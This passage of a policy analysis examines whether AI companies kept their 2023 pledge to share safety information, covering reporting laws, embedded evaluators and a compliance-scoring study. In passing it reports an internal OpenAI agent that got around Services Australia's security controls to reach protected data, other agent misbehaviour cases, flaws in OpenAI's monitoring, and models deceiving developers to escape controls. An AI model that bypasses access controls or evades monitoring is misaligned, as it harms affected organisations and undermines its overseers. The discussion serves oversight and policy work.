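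OpenAI did badly when judged by the pledge's purpose. Services Australia spent four weeks exposed to a flaw that OpenAI knew about, and the agency couldn't protect itself because it hadn't received a warning.

OpenAI also failed a standard that it was recommending to others. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an essay dated 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position that the law should require "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model under development gets around another organisation's security controls and materially accesses its protected systems. That is a fair description of what had happened to Services Australia 12 weeks earlier. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September Canberra time, which was the morning of 9 September in California.

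### The reporting laws

Several laws now require developers to tell an authority about certain incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in an emergency |
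| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | A state office |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly. They include an actual catastrophe, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control over a model. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the agent deceived the company in this way. On this evidence, the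 law would not have required OpenAI to report the breach, however long the company had known about it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. If a company concludes that a model it uses only internally could carry out a devastating cyberattack, this should appear in a summary, normally within three months.

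New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but it too applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't speed up the reporting of other events.

The European rules are broader. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A break-in like the Australian one might count as a cybersecurity breach if it happened in Europe, though a developer could argue that the rules don't cover an internal agent it has never put on the market. Developers who follow the code also give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks around the time of release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the AI Act still applies to it.

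### Do these laws end the pledge?

The companies meant their 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company that wanted to drop the information-sharing pledge could argue that this has now happened, because California and Europe require it to report serious incidents and New York soon will.

The argument is strongest for what companies tell governments about dangerous capabilities. California's summaries and Europe's model reports give officials such information before anything goes wrong, and more reliably than the pledge did. For example, a European official who wants to know whether a new model can help make a pathogen can now consult its model report.

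California's reporting requirement is much weaker for jailbreaks. If a company's testers find a prompt that makes its chatbot give accurate advice on nerve gas, and nobody outside the company has used it, no incident has occurred under the law and the company has nothing to report within 15 days. But the prompt plainly falls under the pledge's title, which covers attempts to circumvent safeguards.

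The argument fails completely for sharing between companies, because none of the three laws requires a developer to warn a competitor. California's state office may receive a full report of an incident at OpenAI, but Anthropic and Google might learn nothing useful from it for months, if ever.

The reporting laws apply to only a few developers with very large models, and New York's law covers only those with very large revenues. If these laws ended the pledge, it would end for some of the 16 signatories, such as OpenAI and Google, which have the most to share, but continue for Cohere and Stability AI, which have much less. It's very unlikely that anyone intended this result in 2023.

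The companies also don't seem to think that regulation has replaced their commitments. OpenAI's Lehane wrote in September 2026, eight months after California's law took effect, that frontier developers still "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. He was arguing for a federal law, so he had a reason to make existing regulation sound weak, but OpenAI could hardly make that argument and also claim that regulation had replaced its commitments.

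This could change if Congress passes a law with reporting duties, rules on testing and a protected channel between developers, which would cover most of what the pledge does. Until then, the better view is that the pledge still binds all 16 signatories as much as it ever did, and that the new laws have superseded only part of it.

### Do reporting duties discourage sharing?

Reporting duties could discourage voluntary sharing, as the Forum warns. Suppose an engineer at company A notices an agent behaving strangely and wants to email CAISI and company B to ask whether they have seen anything similar. Company A's lawyer points out that the email would be evidence of when the company discovered the problem. If the behaviour later turns out to be a critical safety incident, New York could argue that the 72 hours for reporting it began with that email. The lawyer therefore tells the engineer to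 wait until the company is sure, and company B isn't told about the behaviour in the meantime.

The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. A company that must report within days may not yet know the cause or the extent of the damage, and its first account could be wrong.

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to report in the Medicare case, so such a duty can't have discouraged it from sharing. It could have told Australia as early and as informally as it liked, but it waited four weeks because it wanted a thorough analysis. The Forum is asking lawmakers to allow for the same preference for thorough analysis that made OpenAI's notice late. This is the best-documented case, but one case doesn't prove that voluntary notice always fails, and other companies may have given prompt warnings that never became public.

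A reporting deadline normally runs from when a company learns of an incident, so even New York's 72-hour limit would not have shortened the first eight weeks of the delay. OpenAI needed better monitoring to do that, which Lehane also wants the law to require.

Separating first notices from full reports narrows the disagreement. A developer can send a short warning on the first day, mark it as provisional, and explain the cause a month later. It's hard to think of a good reason not to do this after an actual break-in. Near misses are different, because nobody needs the warning to fix something, and a company may stop mentioning them if each one can lead to a fine. One of the Australian recommendations is that the government consider protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as the country's existing "limited use" rules restrict how officials may use what a company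 tells them about a cyberattack.

Lawmakers also have to decide whom developers should notify first. California and New York require reports to the state, and Australia plans to require them to its government, which was also the victim in the Medicare case. If an agent breaks into a private hospital's records, the hospital needs the warning more urgently than any regulator does. OpenAI's proposal to notify affected parties would cover the hospital, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to notify it.

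## What outside researchers and civil society are told

In the 2023 pledge, the companies promised only to "engage closely" with civil society and academia "as appropriate". Most outside researchers get only information that anyone can read online. A few organisations chosen by the companies get far more, including access to unreleased models, but they can't publish everything they learn.

### The Forum's briefs

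The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a mandate to set up a trusted mechanism for sharing information between industry, civil society and government. But the 2025 agreement covers only the member companies, and the Forum names no outside recipient. There is no public sign that any civil society group has received anything through the private channel. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum informs the public through its website and keeps the private channel for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence.

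The website's briefs are mostly about methods. A university researcher can learn how the companies want to rate jailbreaks or sort test results by sensitivity, and can use the same methods, but the briefs don't identify the jailbreaks that members have found. A charity that works on online fraud would learn even less, because the Forum concentrates on large-scale threats such as biological weapons.

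### Threat reports and published incidents

The companies' own threat reports contain real cases. Anthropic's August 2025 report covered unsophisticated criminals who developed and sold ransomware made with AI. In November 2025, Google described malware that uses a general-purpose model to write malicious functions while it runs. Although Meserole directs the private channel, he cited both of these public reports when he testified to Congress about misuse. However, the reports cover only attackers that the companies noticed and chose to write about.

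By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had also published 19 cases in which its own agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Researchers can base tests on these cases. To follow up on the Medicare breach, for example, a university team could give another company's agent a similar research task, block access to the data it needs, and see whether it looks for a way in.

Researchers can't tell from a list of cases how often agents misbehave. If a thorough search of OpenAI's billions of training and evaluation runs produced 19 cases, such behaviour is extremely rare, but there could be many more if OpenAI looked closely at only a small share of the runs. A company that searches less will also find fewer cases to publish, so it may look safer than one that searches well.

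The count also depends on how well OpenAI monitors its agents. According to a note beneath Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system OpenAI had in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this. An outsider with only the list of 19 cases would not have known about the vulnerabilities.

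### Testing from the inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by testing the model alone.

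Private access had already proved useful. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had based part of its case on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

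*Embedded evaluators* go further by working inside the company for weeks or months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

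The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also remove a possible source of warnings. Someone who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic might notice that the two companies' monitoring had the same flaw before either company did.

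The two companies ended up with different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Four assessors at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, for six METR staff | A separate, agreed scope for each assessor |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within categories set in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who may delay publication | No such right reported | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
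| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage belongs to one of the categories it may redact, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. The categories therefore limit Anthropic less than they seem to. If METR thinks a figure is harmless and Anthropic thinks it is commercially sensitive, Anthropic can still redact it.

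Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

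### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things they will examine: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether models do it when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

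METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this resembles contract work. The work may make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't expect an independent verdict from it.

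Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

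The most serious restriction is that Transluce can test at least one of the models OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish the results. The agent that broke into the Medicare site was an internal one, so the public may not see findings about the kind of system that has already caused trouble. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but that committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

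Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

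Mowshowitz argues that the four agreements don't meet Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. This seems right, since Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The agreements plausibly meet the weaker pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a newer set of voluntary commitments.

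### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most revealing product of this kind of access so far. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of better AI, governments and other developers will have less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, which is the sort of emerging risk the pledge was meant to cover.

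METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, starting in August. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

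METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which on a simple reading means that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause.

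Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. There is a safety case for this, because publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But a company would also want to hide such information from competitors for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

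The redactions in METR's pilot study earlier in the year had mattered much less. Except where METR noted otherwise, the four companies had removed nothing important to the study's conclusions. Important redactions were harder to avoid in the November assessment because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is usually a trade secret.

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories announced in October are narrower as written, but they might not have changed much, because Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

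Readers without the redacted evidence can still check part of the argument. METR's main public measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, suggests that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The public evidence is therefore consistent with either a modest or a large speed-up.

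Outsiders can also test the models Anthropic has released, but these give an incomplete picture of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models' scores make that interpretation hard to defend. Outsiders can see these scores in METR's report but can't reproduce them until Anthropic releases the models.

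The 80 per cent figure is much harder to check, and METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they often can't tell from a company's own report.

Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. The public record doesn't establish why. A company that invites evaluators in can also limit what they examine, and this check would have covered something that matters a good deal to outsiders.

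METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful to have in public, and METR could hardly have been so firm about it without the private version of Anthropic's report.

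Elected politicians have seen no more of the redacted evidence than other readers. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. The committee could have offered to read the material in private, but Anthropic could not have stopped it from publishing the material later.

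### Access by invitation

None of the six organisations evaluating models at Anthropic or OpenAI is a university, and the companies chose all of them. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Even if a company picks a good evaluator, it can benefit by choosing one whose questions suit it and leaving out a critic who would ask about something else.

Evaluators may also worry that companies won't invite them back. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its own experience is fairly reassuring, because Anthropic gave it deeper access a few months after METR criticised the company's evidence in May. But METR is well known, and a small university group might not feel able to take the same risk.

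Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, makes a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). The science of whether humans could lose control of AI is young, and researchers haven't settled how to measure the risk. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgments. If METR and a university team disagree about what a test proves, other researchers need the evidence to work out who is right.

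The companies reply that some material would help attackers or competitors, and that evaluators need suitable expertise. Both points are sound, because companies can't give a thousand professors access to an unreleased model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and many wouldn't know how to test it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, also stresses expertise, but adds that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

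This reply is a reason to keep the number of evaluators small, but not a reason to let the company choose them or to exclude academics. A university team could sign the same confidentiality agreement as METR and work on the same secure computers. An outside body could select evaluators from qualified applicants, including some the company dislikes, without letting any more people see the material.

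Even then, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal will meet the objection about invitations only if it lets someone other than the developer choose the evaluators.

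## How to judge whether the pledge was kept

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published the most thorough assessment of whether the companies kept their White House commitments. They scored all 16 signatories on all eight commitments. The companies averaged 53.1 per cent on the information-sharing pledge. Nearly all the points were for joining organisations, and none was for a known warning about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability, so the average doesn't show that the pledge was half kept.

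### Turning the promise into yes-or-no questions

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text, and applied them to 16 companies, for a total of 480 decisions. They looked for evidence in blog posts, technical reports, policies and other material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could influence its own score by deciding what to publish.

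A company got a point if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate evidence.

Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 per cent. All four then discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They call the 75.6 per cent rate substantial agreement, but two people answering "yes" at random half the time would agree on about half the cases. The rate covers all 30 indicators, so agreement on the information-sharing indicators may have been higher or lower.

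The researchers also made their criteria more specific as disagreements came up. This is hard to avoid with such a vague text, but it means they settled some of the rules after seeing the evidence. Small differences in the results don't mean much, because Wang and colleagues put the average for all eight commitments at 52 per cent in the online abstract, 53 in the long version of the paper and 54 in the conference version.

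### The four indicators

Four of the 30 indicators concern the information-sharing pledge.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with companies | Sharing non-public information about risks, capabilities or ways around safeguards, mainly for safety and not as part of a business deal | 9 | 56.3% |
| Sharing with governments | Sharing the same kind of information through a lasting channel that the company uses on its own initiative | 2 | 12.5% |
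| Joining a forum | Belonging to a body that develops standards and best practices for frontier AI safety | 16 | 100% |
| A forum that shares information on risks | Belonging to a body that handles sensitive information and limits who can join and how members use it | 7 | 43.8% |

The 16 companies could each earn one point on each of four indicators, for a total of 64. They earned 34 (9 + 2 + 16 + 7), or 53.1 per cent. Without the indicator for joining a forum, they earned 18 out of 48, or 37.5 per cent.

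Whether information sharing is scored at 53.1 or 37.5 per cent affects how it compares with the other commitments. The higher figure places it fourth of the eight, well ahead of red-teaming at 35 per cent, while the lower one puts it about level with red-teaming.

All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, so the indicator can't distinguish companies that share information from those that don't. It should still count, because joining a forum is the only firm duty in the pledge. For judging whether companies warned anyone, 37.5 per cent is a better starting point, though it is probably too high.

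### What the points were for

| Score for information sharing | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 75% | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| 50% | IBM, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 25% | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum average 83.3 per cent, and the other ten companies average 35 per cent. This gap is partly circular, because the researchers gave one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and they accepted membership of the Forum as proof of both. Without those two points, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would have scored 25 per cent, the same as Apple.

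A company that joined the Forum and shared nothing there would score 75 per cent, the same as Google. If it also signed a testing agreement with the government, it would score 100 per cent.

The Frontier Model Forum's members may also have received some of this credit too early. The study's criteria require a risk-sharing forum to limit what members do with the information, and the limits the Forum has published came with its sharing agreement, three months after the study's cut-off. The Forum's earlier briefings and notices are still a reasonable basis for the point on sharing with companies. If the six members lost that point, the average excluding the indicator for joining a forum would fall from 37.5 to 25 per cent.

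Some of the other points rest on even weaker evidence. IBM and Salesforce got credit for sharing information with other companies because they belong to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, but the appendix gives no example of private information that members exchange there. The researchers did not give Inflection the same point for its work with the Partnership on AI because they saw no private sharing in that group. They gave Stability AI its point for a risk-sharing forum because of its commitments about sharing information on child sexual abuse material, in effect treating those promises as evidence that the company had kept this one.

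Scale AI's score is also wrong in either the main results table or the appendix. The company gets the point for sharing information with companies in the table but not in the appendix, because its partnerships are commercial. If the appendix is right, only eight companies earned this point, and the averages fall to 51.6 per cent with the indicator for joining a forum included and 35.4 per cent without it.

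The indicator for sharing information with governments is the best supported. OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers gave Cohere and Stability AI no credit for attending a Senate forum on AI, because neither company had initiated the meeting and it wasn't part of a continuing exchange. Microsoft and Palantir also got no credit for selling to the government. This seems right, since an agency can buy a chatbot without learning anything about its risks.

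### What the press and the companies reported

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing. Her similar result gives the later study some support because she worked from the companies' replies instead of their published documents. Both reviews still depended on what companies chose to disclose.

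Outside experts criticized the companies that summer, mostly over the commitments as a whole. Merve Hickok, who lectures on AI at Michigan, saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and rights, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok*. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the companies had the trappings of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". He added that they disclosed too little for outsiders to track compliance. Compliance is even harder to track for information sharing than for red-teaming, because the companies promised to publish their red-teaming results but not the information they shared.

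In February 2025 OpenAI reviewed the voluntary commitments it had made at the international AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The review does not address the White House list, but much of it covers the same ground. Under the heading of transparency and information sharing, OpenAI lists its system cards (public reports on its models), its agreement with the US institute and its membership of the Forum. Under the study's criteria, system cards get no credit for information sharing because they are public, and the study had already given OpenAI full marks for the other two.

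OpenAI also wrote that it shares intelligence about misuse with governments, civil society and industry. This could be the most relevant statement in the review, but its examples are four public reports. The review includes no count of private warnings, and its paragraph on the Forum mentions publications and research funding but no exchange between members.

At least eight of the 16 companies have published something about how they meet the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic's web page, which lists each of its commitments beside the actions meant to fulfil it. Such a page saves outsiders a long search and makes gaps easier to see. But Anthropic decides what counts as fulfilment, and readers can't check any exchange of information that the page doesn't describe.

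### How later evidence could change the scores

Much has happened since the end of 2024. The changes below are only examples, because a fair update would require a new search for evidence on all 16 companies.

Google and Microsoft have the clearest case for a higher score because of their May 2026 agreements with CAISI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The researchers accepted similar agreements as evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI has renegotiated those older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A new scorer would therefore have to check that they still provide the same access.

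The Consortium also changed in May 2026, when NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from its name and widened its scope. It will now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that existing members must sign an amendment accepting the new scope to keep their places. NIST expects the group to build on its earlier work, and some of its task groups still deal with evaluation and risk. But it is no longer obvious that the Consortium is dedicated to frontier AI safety, which the study's criteria require.

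| Company | Later evidence | Indicator | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft | Testing agreements with CAISI | Sharing with governments | From 0 to 1, which would give both companies 100% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | New terms for their testing agreements | Sharing with governments | Probably none |
| Amazon | Warned Anthropic about a jailbreak in Fable | Sharing with companies | None, but the existing point would have better evidence behind it |
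| Amazon | Told the Treasury secretary about the same jailbreak | Sharing with governments | None, because one conversation isn't a lasting channel |
| Meta | Disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems | None | None, because public disclosure doesn't count |
| Cohere | The Consortium's new scope | Joining a forum | Possibly from 1 to 0, which would leave it with no points |

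Nolan (2026) reported Meta's disclosure in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The disclosure is probably more useful to other developers than Meta's membership of the Consortium, but only the membership earns a point. Amazon's warning to Anthropic is one of the best examples of what the pledge was for, but it earns no point because it became public through the press, and the researchers excluded press reports.

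The new agreements for Google and Microsoft would raise the total from 34 points to 36, or 56.3 per cent. If the Consortium then stopped counting as a safety forum, the ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum could each lose a point unless they belonged to another suitable body. If all ten did, the average would drop to 40.6 per cent, much lower than in 2024, even though two more companies had agreed to let the government test their models and no company had necessarily shared less.

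### Sharing that outsiders can't see

A company with a low score may be sharing a great deal in private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a company may not be free to disclose what it has told a government or another company. If Nvidia found a flaw in a competitor's model and privately reported it, Nvidia would still score zero for sharing with companies.

Sometimes it is the government that wants secrecy. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House discussed its framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it. Outsiders would have no way to know whether the companies told officials about dangerous capabilities at that meeting, so they couldn't count any such disclosure toward the pledge.

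Because of this uncertainty, a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, but the uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that silent companies are sharing. A company that wants credit can usually say that it has sent warnings without revealing their contents, as the Forum did for its members in February 2026.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A company can keep a promise by doing something it would have done anyway. But a government deciding whether to ask for more voluntary commitments also needs to know whether the last ones changed what companies did.

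The pledge can hardly have caused some of the actions that earned points. NIST (2024) listed Apple among the Consortium's first members in February 2024, five months before Apple accepted the commitments, so Apple's only point for information sharing is for something it did before it signed. Apple might have joined because it expected to sign, but there is no public evidence of that. The Forum's founders had probably started planning it before the White House event. xAI signed a testing agreement with CAISI without ever accepting the commitments.

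Companies can also count the same action towards several promises. OpenAI's 2025 review presents the Forum as progress on the company's summit commitments, although OpenAI helped found the Forum more than three months before the Bletchley summit. The Forum may still help OpenAI keep those commitments, but it wasn't founded because of them.

Comparing companies that signed at different times is one way to look for an effect. Across all eight commitments, the July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act by the end of 2024, so the extra two months probably don't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. That is plausible, since the White House started with companies that were already building the strongest models and had safety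 teams.

A comparison with companies that never signed would be more informative, but very few of them are similar to the signatories, and those that are face many of the same pressures from customers and governments. Internal company records would be better evidence. An August 2023 plan to set up a channel for warning competitors, with the pledge given as the reason, would be fairly convincing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they changed.

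### What a company could publish

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require regular public reports. A company could publish four kinds of evidence about its information sharing without revealing a jailbreak or a trade secret.

| Evidence | What to publish | What can stay secret | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | Warnings sent and received each year, by type and seriousness | The jailbreaks and capabilities themselves | A company could add trivial jailbreaks to raise the total |
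| Time to notify | The median and longest times from discovering a problem to sending the first warning | Which model had the problem | The company decides when it "discovered" something |
| Recipients | How many warnings went to Forum members, other developers, governments and affected organisations | The recipients' names | One warning sent to five companies could look like five warnings |
| Fixes made | How many warnings led a recipient to change a model, safeguard or system, and how long that took | How the fix works | Recipients may not report back, or may already have known about the problem |

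A company might report, for example, that in 2026 it sent 31 warnings about serious jailbreaks and two about dangerous capabilities. The median time to notify was four days and the longest was 29. Of the 33 warnings, 25 went only to Forum members, five went to governments and three to smaller developers. Recipients reported 14 fixes. These figures would not help an attacker, but a customer or lawmaker could use them to ask why one warning took 29 days.

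OpenAI took roughly that long to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after its security team had documented it. The longest time matters because a median alone would not show such a case.

Even simple figures can reveal commercially sensitive information. If a company reports one warning about a dangerous capability in March, outsiders may guess that it has a powerful new model. Publishing the figures once a year, after a delay, would largely prevent this. The Frontier Model Forum could also publish totals for its six members, which it didn't do in its February 2026 update. Totals alone could hide a member that contributes nothing, so the Forum should also publish how many members sent at least one serious warning.

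An independent evaluator would need to check the figures. One who already works inside a company could compare them with its records and confirm the totals without publishing any of the warnings. The evaluator should also count the serious findings that the company decided not to share, because a report of no warnings can have different explanations. A company with no frontier model may honestly report that it found nothing to warn about, but one that found 40 serious jailbreaks and sent no warnings would have a hard time arguing that it was still working toward information sharing.
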